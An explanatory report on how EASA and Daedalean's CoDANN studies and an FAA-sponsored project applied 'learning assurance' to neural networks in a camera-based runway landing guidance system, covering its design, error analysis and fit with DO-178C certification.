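# EASA and Daedalean's studies of design assurance for neural networks in visual landing guidance

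## Why did existing aviation rules offer no way to approve a neural network?

Between 2019 and 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which develops the EU's aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft, worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on how a regulator could approve a neural network for safety-critical use in flight. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights, often millions of them, that a computer has adjusted by working through examples. EASA and Daedalean proposed a method they called learning assurance in two reports titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN, March 2020, and CoDANN II, May 2021). In a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Daedalean also tried the method on its own Visual Landing System (VLS), which uses a camera to find a runway and compute the aircraft's position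 relative to it. That project led to the FAA landing report of November 2021, which contains most of the public data.

No European rule banned neural networks from aircraft, but the accepted means of compliance for software did not suit them. Means of compliance are the methods that an authority accepts as evidence that an applicant has met a rule, and those for software assume that somebody wrote the function down. EASA judged in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) that the design rules themselves already left room for machine learning, and that a requirement such as CS 25.1309, which governs the safety of systems on large aeroplanes, could still apply.

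### How regulators approve avionics

Nobody can test a flight computer in every situation it will meet, so authorities also judge how its makers built it. Development assurance is the planned, documented work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and code. Engineers rely mainly on two guidance documents, each with an American and a European number: ARP4754A (ED-79A) for aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C (ED-12C) for software. Complex electronic hardware has its own, DO-254 (ED-80). The development process is V-shaped when drawn as a diagram. Engineers break the requirements for the whole aircraft down into requirements for systems, then for single items of equipment, then for software and hardware. After building the software and hardware, they work back up, verifying each level against its requirements.

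How much of this work an applicant must do depends on what happens if the function fails. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, the FAA landing report, went through the possible failures of the VLS as an aid to a pilot in daylight and good visibility. They classed the failure as minor if the guidance disappears and the crew knows it, because the pilot lands by eye with a little more work. If the guidance is wrong but looks right, they classed the failure as major, because safety margins shrink a good deal before the crew notices. Each severity corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL): A where a failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers have the most to do at level A, where other people must independently check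 much of the work, and have nothing to do under DO-178C at level E.

The core of the method is tracing. Balduzzi and colleagues give a requirement that the piece of VLS software running one of the neural networks must complete a pass through the network in less than 5 milliseconds. An engineer can trace this upward to a system requirement on the longest tolerable delay between camera image and guidance, and would trace it downward to more detailed requirements, particular functions in the source code, and a test that times the pass on the target computer. Because the links run both ways, a reviewer can also ask which requirement any line of code serves. A line that serves none must be removed or explained.

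Developers then have to show that their tests reached the code. For the most critical software, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which the NASA researcher Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. The tests have to invoke every entry and exit point, make every decision come out each possible way, and give every condition within a decision each possible value. DO-178C also requires something Goodloe's list omits: the tests must show each condition changing the outcome on its own. Suppose a program displays guidance only if it has a firm lock on the runway and the estimated error is small. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other stays true. If a programmer has added behaviour that nobody asked for, checking coverage this way has a fair chance of exposing it.

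### How a network comes by its function

The networks in all three studies were trained by supervised learning. The developers want a function *f* that turns an input *x* into the correct output *y*. For the VLS network that estimates runway geometry, *x* is a small image containing a runway and *y* is a set of six numbers describing where the runway lies in the image. People can write such a function by hand, as they did in older computer vision, but Balduzzi and colleagues judge the result to be far less accurate than the system needs.

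So the developers collect pairs of inputs and right answers. The answers, or labels, often come from people marking images, which means that each contains a small error. The developers then choose a family of functions f̂ with adjustable weights, and a loss function *m*, which returns a number for how far an output falls from its label. If the output is a single number, the squared difference between the two will do. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the *n* training pairs small:

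E_in = (1/n) Σ m(f̂(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The usual search method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few examples at a time, computes which way each weight should move to lower the loss, moves it slightly that way, and repeats.

A small E_in proves little by itself, since a network with enough weights can memorise the training pairs and do badly on everything else, which is called overfitting. To detect it, machine-learning engineers keep some labelled data out of training. They compare candidate networks on a validation set and pick one. If they go back to the validation set often enough, their choices start to fit it too, so they hold back a third set, the test set, until they have chosen. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the current edition of the 2021 report, call the wording of a CoDANN passage on the difference between validation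 and test sets "somewhat misleading", and put the test set outside the loop of training and validation.

Balduzzi and colleagues consider only networks whose weights stay fixed after training. In its roadmap, EASA called learning in flight incompatible with current certification processes.

### Where the trace stops

One sample requirement, from the same list as the 5-millisecond limit, is that the software shall output runway geometry corresponding to a runway within the image. This requirement is easy to trace up to higher-level requirements, but it can't be traced down to specific parameters in the network, because nobody can identify which ones represent, for example, the runway's left edge. The network has 1.7 million parameters in the part that processes the image and another 550,000 in the part that produces the numbers. The VLS runs four such networks side by side, for a total of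 roughly nine million parameters.

Code coverage is also weak evidence that a network works correctly. The code that executes a network is mostly multiplication and addition, with very little branching, so processing any single image will exercise nearly every line. Some researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but Goodloe concludes that such coverage is easy to reach and means little. Code coverage is, if anything, weaker evidence, because an untrained network with random weights would score about as well.

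Goodloe argues that the problem starts earlier, with the specification. Conventional assurance depends on what Goodloe calls an actionable specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough for an engineer to deduce what would count as wrong. Someone who trains a network to recognise birds may have gigabytes of photographs but no such statement of what a hummingbird is, so the photographs serve as the specification. A tester can check the network on photographs held back from training, but has at best a statistical argument about how it will handle any others.

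The runway case is somewhat easier to specify than the hummingbird. Each image has a right answer, because a person can mark the pixels where the runway's corners lie. An engineer can also say how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. But nobody can write down the rule that leads from pixels to corners in low sun, with trees across the threshold, at an airfield the developers never visited. Engineers can check the network's answers one image at a time, but the concern is how it will perform on all the images for which nobody has marked the corners.

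Engineers can state some properties of a network exactly. A popular example is local robustness, which requires the network to return the same class, N(x) = N(x₀), for every input *x* within a distance δ of a given input x₀. Automated tools can check this on small networks, but the check is of limited use because the network can return the same wrong class for all of those inputs.

EASA's roadmap also listed the lack of standard metrics for accuracy, the risk of bias in the data, and outputs that shift after changes to the input too small for a person to see. The agency clarified that a neural network with fixed weights is deterministic in the mathematical sense, although people often call such networks non-deterministic. They are still unpredictable, because nobody can tell from the design what a network will return for a new input.

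Goodloe advises starting with systems for which engineers have an actionable specification, such as the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Goodloe would leave perception, where the only specification is a large data set, to basic research, but EASA and Daedalean started with it.

### EASA's roadmap

EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018 and published the roadmap in February 2020, a month before CoDANN. The agency accepted in the roadmap that existing development assurance could not deal with the learned parts of a design, and it named four building blocks for a replacement framework.

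An applicant always starts with the trustworthiness analysis, which covers the seven requirements of the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, including human oversight and technical robustness. Learning assurance shifts scrutiny from code to data and training. It covers whether the data sets are correct, complete and unbiased, and how accurately the trained model performs. Explainability means giving people an understandable account of how a system reached its output. EASA illustrated this with a network that distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. The last block, safety risk mitigation, applies when people cannot understand the network's inner workings well enough. The applicant might then keep a human in command, or monitor the network's output and fall back on a conventional system. EASA thought the weight on the last three blocks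 could vary with the application and how critical its function is.

The agency also sorted applications by how much the machine does. At Level 1 it gives a human routine (1A) or reinforced (1B) assistance. At Level 2 the human and machine collaborate. The human performs the function while the machine monitors at 2A, and these roles are reversed at 2B. At Level 3 the machine performs functions without human intervention in operation, although people still take part in design and oversight. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two uses for the VLS that could fall at opposite ends of this scale, advice to a pilot and fully autonomous landing.

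EASA planned to issue its first guidance for Level 1 in 2021, Level 2 in 2022 and Level 3 in 2024. Based on the industry plans it knew of, it expected the first approvals in 2025 and autonomous commercial air transport from about 2035. EASA later set objectives for developers, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for achieving them.

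### The contracts and the three reports

EASA acknowledged in the roadmap that its staff did not build machine-learning systems and risked knowing less than the engineers whose work they had to judge. One remedy was the Innovation Partnership Contract, under which EASA works with a company on a project still at the concept stage. The company gets technical expertise from the agency and a grounding in aviation's safety culture, which matters most to newcomers. The agency sees new technology early and can look for gaps in its rules before it receives an application.

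Daedalean was one such newcomer. EASA described it as a Zurich start-up, founded in 2016, that aimed to build and certify a fully autonomous autopilot. Daedalean had a commercial as well as a scholarly interest in the joint reports, which it describes on its website as pre-work for certifying neural networks.

The CoDANN contract ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced a 135-page report, of which a 104-page extract is public. Its running example was visual landing guidance. According to Cima and colleagues, its main products were the W-shaped process, which adapts the V-shaped development process to learned functions, and an approach to including neural networks in a safety assessment.

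A follow-up study, CoDANN II, ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and produced a full report of 136 pages. The partners changed the example from visual landing guidance to visual traffic detection, in which a network looks for other aircraft in camera images. They also covered topics that CoDANN had left out, chiefly explainability and moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware.

The FAA project ran from September 2020 to September 2021, overlapping with CoDANN II, and returned to landing. The partners chose small privately operated aircraft as a low-risk starting point. They wanted to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification practice, and whether a camera could back up satellite navigation when GPS fails or someone tampers with the signal. The 140-page report is dated 27 November 2021. According to AVweb (2022), the FAA released it on 23 May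 2022.

These studies did not lead to any approval or certified product. CoDANN II has six authors from EASA and seven from Daedalean, which makes it look more official than it is. Daedalean holds the copyright, and the disclaimer says the text is not binding advice and gives no grounds for "any expectations with respect to any future certification or approval whatsoever". EASA (2021) made a bolder claim in its publicity, announcing that the CoDANN project had shown the use of neural networks in safety-critical applications to be feasible. That description is generous, because the process was worked out on one example and under what EASA itself had called "certain assumptions".

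The FAA landing report is Daedalean's work. The FAA sponsored the project and its researchers attended the flight tests in Florida, but according to a notice at the front, the findings are the authors' own and the document "does not constitute FAA policy". Five of the report's sixteen authors were also among the seven people from Daedalean who wrote CoDANN II. The most detailed public trial of learning assurance on a landing system therefore comes from people who helped develop the process and were applying it to their own company's product.

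## How does the system turn camera images into landing guidance?

The VLS uses a camera to show how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and from the intended descent path. An instrument landing system does roughly the same with radio signals from the ground, but the VLS needs no equipment at the airfield. Balduzzi and colleagues cite figures that put 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes in the landing phase, and others that put more than 90% of accidents in good visual conditions. The second figure partly reflects when people choose to fly, but it helps to explain why Daedalean started with fair weather and daylight. The system's operating limits are as follows.

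| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Runway | Active, hard surface, visible markings, listed in the onboard database |
| Light | Daytime, sun more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Distance to the threshold (the near end of the runway) | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (about 560 m to 3.7 km) |
| Height above ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Descent angle | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation from the centreline | Up to 5° |
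| Camera direction relative to the runway | Up to 30° sideways, 20° in pitch, 30° in roll |

These limits do not cover the landing itself, although the FAA landing report has "autoland" in its title. An aircraft 0.3 nautical miles out on a typical 3° descent is still about 30 m up. Balduzzi and colleagues leave the rest of the descent to a later extension or another system. They also exclude unpowered approaches and any flying around the airfield before the long final approach.

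### Finding the runway

The camera takes six images a second, each 4,096 by 3,000 pixels. It has a global shutter, which exposes all the pixels at once so that movement doesn't skew the picture. For the flight tests, the engineers mounted it under the right wing of a Cessna 182.

Each image goes first to the runway detector, a neural network that draws a tight box around anything it identifies as a runway and gives each box a confidence score. The detector processes each image independently, so it can miss a runway for a moment or briefly find one that isn't there. A tracker, written as conventional software, links the boxes over time. For each runway it runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next measurement from a simple model of motion, then corrects the prediction when the measurement arrives. The tracker also estimates how the camera has moved, so that it doesn't treat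 a turn of the aircraft as movement of the runway.

If a new box lies close enough to a runway's predicted position, the tracker adds it to that runway's track. Otherwise it starts a new track. It deletes a track after a set number of images without a matching box, and makes a track available for selection only once it has enough detections and high enough confidence. During cruise, the VLS provides only a list of the runways in view, with a confidence for each.

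The pilot can then pick a runway on the display, or the flight plan can name it in advance. The software matches the choice to a database entry, which holds the runway's name, the coordinates of its two ends, its width and its slope. The VLS is not meant to choose between runways that lie side by side, so the pilot or flight plan must specify which one to use. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the match is correct when they describe the rest of the design. This is a large assumption, because if the match is wrong, the system could guide the aircraft to the wrong runway even if every later step works perfectly.

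The traffic detection system in CoDANN II has much the same front end as the VLS. Cima and colleagues describe a camera-based system that detects aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, including those without the equipment that existing collision-avoidance systems rely on. Conventional software masks out parts of the aircraft's own body, normalises the colours and cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network returns a box, category and confidence for each object it finds, and a tracker turns these into tracks. About once a second, the system reports each object's category, size, relative position and time to collision. Like the VLS, it has one version that advises a pilot and another that feeds a fully autonomous flight computer. It has no equivalent of the network and converter that the VLS uses after finding a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the VLS's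 runway detector as essentially the same system and refer readers to CoDANN II for its analysis, so much of the public detail about runway detection in the VLS comes from the description of the traffic detection system.

CoDANN seems to have concentrated on finding the runway too. EASA's summary of the landing system, in Issue 2 of its concept paper on guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications, lists a camera, conventional pre-processing, a network that classifies runways and puts a box around them, and conventional tracking and filtering. The input is a 512 by 512 pixel image, and the suggested measures cover whether the network finds the runway and how well its box overlaps the true one. EASA drew on both CoDANN and the FAA landing report for this summary, so it isn't always clear which details belong to CoDANN's design. Balduzzi and colleagues do say that CoDANN had already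 covered runway detection, so they concentrate on the network that comes next.

### Describing a runway in six numbers

Once the VLS has locked on to a runway, the software enlarges the detector's box to three times its size, cuts out that part of the image and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. This crop goes to the runway extractor, the network that estimates the runway's geometry.

The aircraft's pose has six parts, three for position and three for orientation, so the extractor has to supply at least six numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues rejected the obvious choice, the runway's four corners, which would give eight. The corners often can't be seen, because trees or weather can hide them and the near ones drop out of view when the aircraft passes the threshold. Small errors in a corner's position also badly affect the computed altitude, because they change the angle between the runway's two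 sides, which the altitude calculation depends on.

They chose these six parameters instead:

- the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's two sides would meet if extended (two numbers)
- the inclination angle, the left-right angle and the bisector angle, which together describe how the runway lies in the image and how widely its sides open out
- the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.

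Most of this information comes from long lines. If trees cover the last part of a runway's edge, the rest of the edge still shows where the line runs, and the vanishing point can even lie outside the picture. Balduzzi and colleagues also wanted features that airport standards fix, so that the network could work on runways it had never seen. Using long lines reduces the problem of hidden corners but doesn't remove it, because one of the six numbers is the distance to the threshold. If trees hide that end of the runway, the network has to estimate the distance from what is still visible.

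The extractor is a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters across an image to pick out edges and larger patterns. Its main part is MobileNetV1, a compact design originally meant for phones. A smaller part turns the resulting features into 27 numbers. Six are the runway parameters, and the other 21 describe how uncertain those parameters are and how their errors are correlated. A full table of variances and covariances for six quantities has 36 entries, but it is symmetric, so 21 are enough. The network outputs these 21 as a log-Cholesky decomposition, which always produces a valid table and so prevents impossible values such as a negative variance.

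Those 21 numbers cover what Balduzzi and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image: a distant runway covers few pixels, and haze blurs its edges for any observer. They do not cover epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the network's own ignorance, for instance because its training data had too few runways of a certain kind. This is why the VLS runs four copies of the extractor. Daedalean trained them in the same way from different random starting weights, and the software checks how far they disagree. The final estimate γ̄ of a parameter is the average of the four estimates γₖ. Its variance is the average of the four variances σₖ² that the copies report, plus the spread between their estimates:

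Var = (1/4) Σ σₖ² + (1/4) Σ (γₖ − γ̄)²

Suppose the four copies estimate an angle as 9.8°, 10.0°, 10.0° and 10.2°, each with a standard deviation of 0.1°. The combined estimate is 10.0° with a standard deviation of about 0.17°, because the spread among the four estimates adds more variance than the copies' own standard deviations do. The same figures help the VLS reject images unlike its training data. The method works only if the copies make different errors, but they share an architecture and a training set, so they could all produce similar wrong estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to study this possibility.

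### From shape to position

A single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the VLS takes the runway width from its database. The pose converter then uses an explicit formula to calculate the aircraft's pose from this width and the six parameters. The converter is conventional software that involves no learning, so engineers can check it by ordinary methods.

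They still need to know how much an error in the image matters. For an aircraft lined up with the runway, a simple pinhole camera gives a good idea. If the focal length is *f* pixels and the runway is *W* metres wide, then at a distance of *Z* metres the threshold is *w* pixels wide in the image:

w = fW / Z, so Z = fW / w

An error of one pixel in *w* shifts the estimated distance by about Z² / (fW). For a runway 30 m wide and an illustrative focal length of 5,000 pixels (not Daedalean's figure), the shift is about 90 m at the outer operating limit of 2 nautical miles. At 3 km, where the threshold is 50 pixels wide, it is about 60 m. At 500 m, where the threshold is 300 pixels wide, it is 1.7 m.

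This slightly overstates the VLS's performance at short range, because the extractor works on the shrunken crop, not the full image. If the runway fills a third of the crop's width, one crop pixel covers about seven camera pixels at 500 m and slightly more than one at 3 km. An error of one crop pixel would then mean about 12 m at 500 m and 70 m at 3 km. A good network can locate an edge more finely than a pixel, so these figures give only a rough scale for the error.

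Errors in the runway width affect the computed distance much more than the computed descent angle. If the extractor measures the width incorrectly but places the threshold correctly below the vanishing point, the altitude and distance are wrong by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. A wrong width in the database has the same effect. If the database lists a 30 m runway as 29 m wide, every distance and altitude comes out about 3% too small, but the descent angle hardly changes.

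Balduzzi and colleagues carried out a fuller analysis. They calculated how fast distance, altitude, glide slope and lateral deviation change when each of the six parameters changes slightly, again for a runway 30 m wide. They did this for poses from 500 m to 3 km out, with descent angles from 2.5° to 8°, up to 5° to either side of the centreline and at least 60 m above the ground. They found the results robust to errors in all six parameters, with four exceptions:

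- distance is sensitive to the left-right angle at medium distances when the aircraft is far off to one side
- distance is sensitive to the bisector angle at medium distances and low altitudes
- altitude is sensitive to the left-right angle when the aircraft is both far away and high
- lateral deviation is sensitive to the left-right angle when the aircraft is far off to one side.

They judged distance, altitude and glide slope very robust for an aircraft lined up with the runway and less than 1 km away, which is consistent with the small errors in the pinhole example at 500 m. Geometry also explains the exception about altitude. For a camera above the centreline looking straight along the runway, the angle α between the two sides depends only on the runway's width *W* and the camera's height *h*: tan(α/2) = W / (2h). On a 3° approach at 3 km, α is about 11°, and an error of one degree changes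 the computed altitude by roughly 15 m. At 1 km, the same error changes it by less than 2 m.

The two calculations agree less well on distance. In the pinhole example, the error is largest at the far end of a straight approach, which isn't among the four exceptions. The calculations don't measure exactly the same thing, since Balduzzi and colleagues vary one parameter at a time and the example varies a width in pixels. The researchers also don't say how small an effect has to be to count as robust, and they drew their plots on a scale that runs up to 200 m. Their analysis leaves out the outermost 700 m of the operating range, where errors should be larger still. It also keeps the aircraft pointing parallel to the runway, although the operating limits allow it to point up to 30° away, as aircraft do in a crosswind.

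Because the six parameters fix the pose, the display can draw the runway's outline over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline looks right, the pose must be right too, provided the database is correct. This holds mathematically, but nobody looking at a tablet in a moving cockpit will notice that an outline is one pixel too wide, and at 3 km that pixel could mean a position error of 60 m. The outline is therefore a good check against gross errors, such as a lock on the wrong object, but a weak one against small errors.

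### From position to guidance

The converter calculates a new pose for each image, and these poses fluctuate. A second Kalman filter, a type that can handle the converter's nonlinear formula, smooths them. It predicts the next pose from a model of an aircraft descending towards a runway and combines this with the pose from the image, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter does not use the pilot's control inputs or the aircraft's motion sensors, because Daedalean wanted the result to depend on images alone. The software then uses the runway's slope from the database to correct the altitude and glide slope.

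During descent, the VLS outputs the selected runway, the aircraft's position relative to it, the vertical and horizontal deviations from the intended path, and whether the system is healthy. The position and deviations come with uncertainties. The deviations are angles, with the vertical one measured from a point 1 km beyond the threshold and the horizontal one from a point 2 km beyond it. An aircraft 50 m to the right of the centreline is therefore about 0.6° off at 3 km from the threshold and 1.1° off at the inner limit of 560 m.

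Balduzzi and colleagues call the camera the system's only external sensor, but this is true only of the pose calculation. EASA includes receiving GPS data among the system's functions. The prototype used GPS to help select the runway before the approach began, and one of the planned checks on whether the aircraft is within the operating limits takes a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation. To serve as a backup for GPS, the VLS would need another way to do these two jobs.

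In the first of the two use cases, pilot assistance, the guidance appears on a cockpit display and stops when the aircraft leaves the operating limits. The pilot can see the runway and can ignore the display. EASA classified this use as Level 1A because the system gives information without suggesting an action or decision. In the second use case, full autonomy, no human is in the loop. The flight plan names the runway, another system brings the aircraft within range, and the VLS then sends the aircraft's position and deviations directly to the autopilot. EASA expects to classify this use as Level 2 or higher, and the flight tests did not include it.

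## What does learning assurance require, and what is it meant to show?

Most of the VLS is conventional software, so engineers can trace and test the tracker, pose converter and filter under DO-178C. Learning assurance extends development assurance to the runway detector and runway extractor, which they can't treat this way. It is meant to show that a network will be about as accurate on images nobody has labelled as on those its developers checked, and that it will stay accurate once it runs on the aircraft. In slides on the first CoDANN project, EASA called this guarantee of generalization "a crucial characteristic" of the concept.

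The W-shaped process should produce the evidence. It adds a second descent and climb to the conventional V because developers in effect build the network twice. They train it on development computers and check it, which brings them to the middle peak of the W, then rebuild it for the aircraft's hardware and check it again.

Balduzzi and colleagues fit the W alongside the V by allocating each requirement to hardware, software or data. A software requirement, such as the 5-millisecond limit on a pass through the network, follows DO-178C. A data requirement describes the network's inputs and outputs or the conditions in which it must work, and follows the W. No piece of equipment can have data requirements alone, because a network needs hardware or software to run and cannot be verified separately.

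### The nine steps

| Step | Input | Output | Error to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | System requirements and intended use | Requirements for the network, including its operating conditions | Missing or wrong conditions |
| Data management | Operating conditions | Separate, labelled training, validation and test sets | Gaps in the data, wrong labels |
| Learning process management | Network requirements, data available | Metrics, targets, candidate designs and training set-up, fixed in advance | Targets that shift to suit the results, networks too complex for the data |
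| Model training | Training and validation sets, training set-up | One chosen network and a record of the experiments | Overfitting and underfitting |
| Learning process verification | Chosen network, test set | Accuracy on unseen data, analysis of failures | Poor generalization, systematic errors |
| Model implementation | Verified network | A version that the aircraft's hardware can run | Properties lost in conversion |
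| Inference model verification and integration | Converted network, data sets, surrounding software | Accuracy, speed and memory use on the aircraft's hardware | Differences from the trained network, errors the filters can't handle |
| Independent data and learning verification | Records of the earlier steps | Confirmation that the data fit the requirements and that developers used them properly | Test data used in training, misidentified operating conditions |
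| Requirements verification | Finished software or hardware, its requirements | Test results for each requirement | Requirements that the product does not meet |

Developers may go back a step, for instance to collect more images if training falls short. They then have to record the change and work out whether it weakens the argument that the network will generalize.

### One requirement from start to finish

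One sample requirement for the software that contains the extractor is that it "shall identify runways with a distance > 0.3 and < 2 NM". The range comes from the VLS's operating limits. This counts as a data requirement because it determines which images the developers must collect. It doesn't specify how accurately the network must locate the runway. None of the other sample requirements gives an accuracy figure either, so a later step has to set one.

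In data management, the team collects images across this range of distances, in different light and weather and from different camera angles. Distance is one of the easier conditions to cover, because every approach from two miles out passes through the whole range. Trained annotators then mark the runway in each image, taking about 20 seconds per image. Daedalean keeps the annotators separate from the developers, who send written instructions, receive a batch of labels and inspect a small random sample. The developers can accept or reject the batch but can't correct it.

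These rules are mainly meant to prevent systematic labelling errors, which are hard to find later. If the labels always put the threshold slightly too far away, the network will learn the same mistake and still score well against them. Daedalean also keeps every batch of labels, data set and trained network in a store that allows no deletions. Each entry has a code computed from its contents, along with the codes of the items used to make it, so an engineer can trace a network back to every image used to produce it. This restores some of the traceability that learning removes, but it doesn't explain why a network gives a particular answer.

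In the next step, learning process management, the team must set the missing pass mark. The extractor doesn't output a distance, so the team must translate the tolerable error in distance into tolerable errors in the six image parameters. For each parameter and validation set, Daedalean tracked the median error, the 95th-percentile error and the share of errors within one reported standard deviation, which should be about 68% if the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate. None of these metrics separates near runways from far ones. A target for the 95th percentile doesn't limit the size of the largest 5% of errors, so if images taken close to the two-mile limit made up less than 5% of the set, the network could fail on all of them and still meet the target.

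Training then proceeds by trial and error. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with four simplified experiments on the runway detector. In the first, the loss fell on the training images but rose on the validation images, a sign that the network was memorising the training images. In the second, they simplified the network and altered the training images more, but it did worse on both sets. In the third, they varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) during training, which narrowed the gap between the sets, but the network missed the target. In the fourth, they altered the images further and lowered the learning rate, and the network met the target. Throughout, developers must keep the metrics, targets and training software unchanged and write down what they expect from each experiment, so that a reviewer can tell a justified choice from a lucky one.

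Learning process verification should test the chosen network on images that played no part in choosing it. Ideally, a different team builds this test set from the written requirements, which also checks whether the requirements define the operating conditions unambiguously. Daedalean's procedure is to set some recordings aside straight after the flights and leave them unlabelled until the final check, so that nobody can train on them. For the FAA project, however, the company didn't create a test set. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the system was still being designed and that a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. They used the validation images instead. This shows how the analysis would work, but the accuracy figures may be too high, because the developers had already used those images to compare candidate networks.

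The same step includes a search for the worst errors. Some came from runways so far away that they were small and blurred, and others from images taken closer than the 0.3-mile limit. Balduzzi and colleagues call the long-range errors an expected limitation, but the network could still fall short of the requirement. If any of those runways were less than two miles away, the developers would have to improve the network or narrow the range.

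After converting the network for the aircraft, engineers run the labelled images through it again to check that the errors haven't grown, and test it together with the filters. Reviewers then confirm that the images cover distances from 0.3 to 2 nautical miles and that no test image was used in training. The last step is to test the requirement itself, under normal conditions and abnormal ones, such as a runway just beyond the two-mile limit.

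Balduzzi and colleagues cover this last step in two sentences. The prototype ran on commercial development hardware, and its software was not intended to meet DO-178C. They acknowledge that their work is "not a full certification exercise", so the VLS is an incomplete worked example of the W-shaped process.

### What CoDANN II corrected

Cima and colleagues kept CoDANN's steps but renamed two, as EASA had in its April 2021 guidance. "Inference model verification" became "inference model verification and integration", and "data verification" became "independent data and learning verification". The longer names describe the work better, because engineers have to check the converted network together with the software around it, and reviewers have to check how developers used the data as well as the data themselves.

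Cima and colleagues keep the test set out of model training but allow developers to evaluate several finished models on it under careful control. If a team tests ten equally good networks and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck, and the network will probably do a little worse on new images.

### The argument behind the steps

Balduzzi and colleagues develop the argument for the VLS over several chapters. Put in order, it has six premises:

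1. The developers have defined the operating conditions correctly.
2. The data represent those conditions.
3. The network performs about as well on new images from those conditions as it did in development.
4. The version on the aircraft keeps that performance.
5. In flight, the system uses the network only on images from those conditions.
6. The rest of the system can tolerate the errors that remain.

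The claim that the system is safe needs all six, but they require different kinds of evidence. It is easiest to measure whether the aircraft version keeps its performance, because engineers can run the same labelled images through both versions and compare the results. The evidence for generalization also comes largely from measurement. Developers measure the error on the test set, and mathematical bounds limit how far the error on all possible images is likely to exceed the error measured in development. These bounds assume that the images used in development are a fair sample of what the system will meet, which developers have to justify partly by judgement.

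Developers can check whether their data are complete by dividing the operating conditions into cells, such as a range of distances combined with a range of descent angles, and counting the images in each. For the data to be representative, the proportions must also match real operations, which requires estimating how often pilots will land in rain or towards a low sun. Balduzzi and colleagues leave this estimate to a production-level analysis. They judge that their own data are incomplete.

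Engineers can measure how well the system rejects unsuitable images, but only for the kinds they thought to collect. They can calculate how errors pass through the pose converter and filter. But they can only judge whether a pilot would notice wrong guidance in time, and the classification of wrong guidance as a major failure, rather than something worse, depends on that judgement.

The definition of the operating conditions rests almost entirely on judgement, and the other premises depend on it. Balduzzi and colleagues list the sun's position, season, runway lights, surrounding terrain and weather, which they divide into clouds and precipitation. Suppose a runway is still wet after a shower and reflects the sun. The list has no entry for a wet surface under a clear sky, so the developers might not collect any such images. A separate team building the test set from the same list could leave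 them out too. The network's score would then look good despite the gap.

Balduzzi and colleagues recognise that a list of explicit conditions can miss things that are hard to describe. They suggest also running algorithms over large numbers of unlabelled images to find patterns that people overlooked, although the resulting description would be harder to interpret. This could help with the wet runway, but only if the images included one.

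### The certification plan and DO-178C

An applicant needs to agree with the authority in advance on what will count as evidence. For conventional software, the main document is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. Balduzzi and colleagues add a Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification (PLAC), which can be a separate document or part of an existing plan. In it, the applicant sets out how and at what stage of development it will meet each objective. The objectives include learning assurance, trustworthiness, explainability and safety risk mitigation, and some apply only to the whole system or aircraft. For example, a network's developers can't show by themselves that a pilot will understand the display. Balduzzi and colleagues explain what the plan should cover but don't include one for the VLS.

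They also consider what each of the ten groups of objectives in DO-178C would mean for a neural network. Six groups need additional documents, and four carry over without any: verification of the high-level requirements, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority.

| DO-178C activity | Usual evidence | Additional evidence for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and standards for requirements, design and code | PLAC, data management plan, standards for network design |
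| Development | Requirements, architecture, source code | Data requirements, training and validation sets, record of the training design, network structure and weights |
| Verification of the design | Reviews of the architecture and low-level requirements | Reviews of the network design and data, analysis of how well the data cover the requirements |
| Verification of the code | Code reviews, tracing from code to low-level requirements | Report on the network's performance, including robustness and generalization |
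| Testing | Tests of all requirements on the target computer or an equivalent | Results on the test set, in training and on the target |
| Verification of the testing | Review of the tests, structural coverage of the code | Review of how well the test set covers the operating conditions |

Balduzzi and colleagues keep every objective, because the program that executes the network is still ordinary software and needs all the usual evidence. But tracing to low-level requirements and measuring code coverage aren't meaningful for the learned weights, so a performance report and an analysis of data coverage replace them.

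Data coverage shows only that the tests included the expected conditions. It doesn't help to expose functions that nobody asked for, as code coverage does. A network could have learned to use a hangar beside the runway as a cue even if the tests covered every condition in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues look for such behaviour by blurring parts of the image and measuring how the output changes, but their mapping doesn't include this check.

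Carrying over the verification of high-level requirements unchanged also seems optimistic. For a network, these requirements include the operating conditions, and an omission there is hard to notice and weakens the rest of the argument.

### Does following the process make the product safe?

A common objection to development assurance is that a team can write every plan, hold every review and still build something dangerous. Defenders of the conventional process can point to decades of certified software in service, but learning assurance had no such record when the studies appeared. Cima and colleagues mention reports of successful trials in other aviation applications, though trials are much weaker evidence than years of operation.

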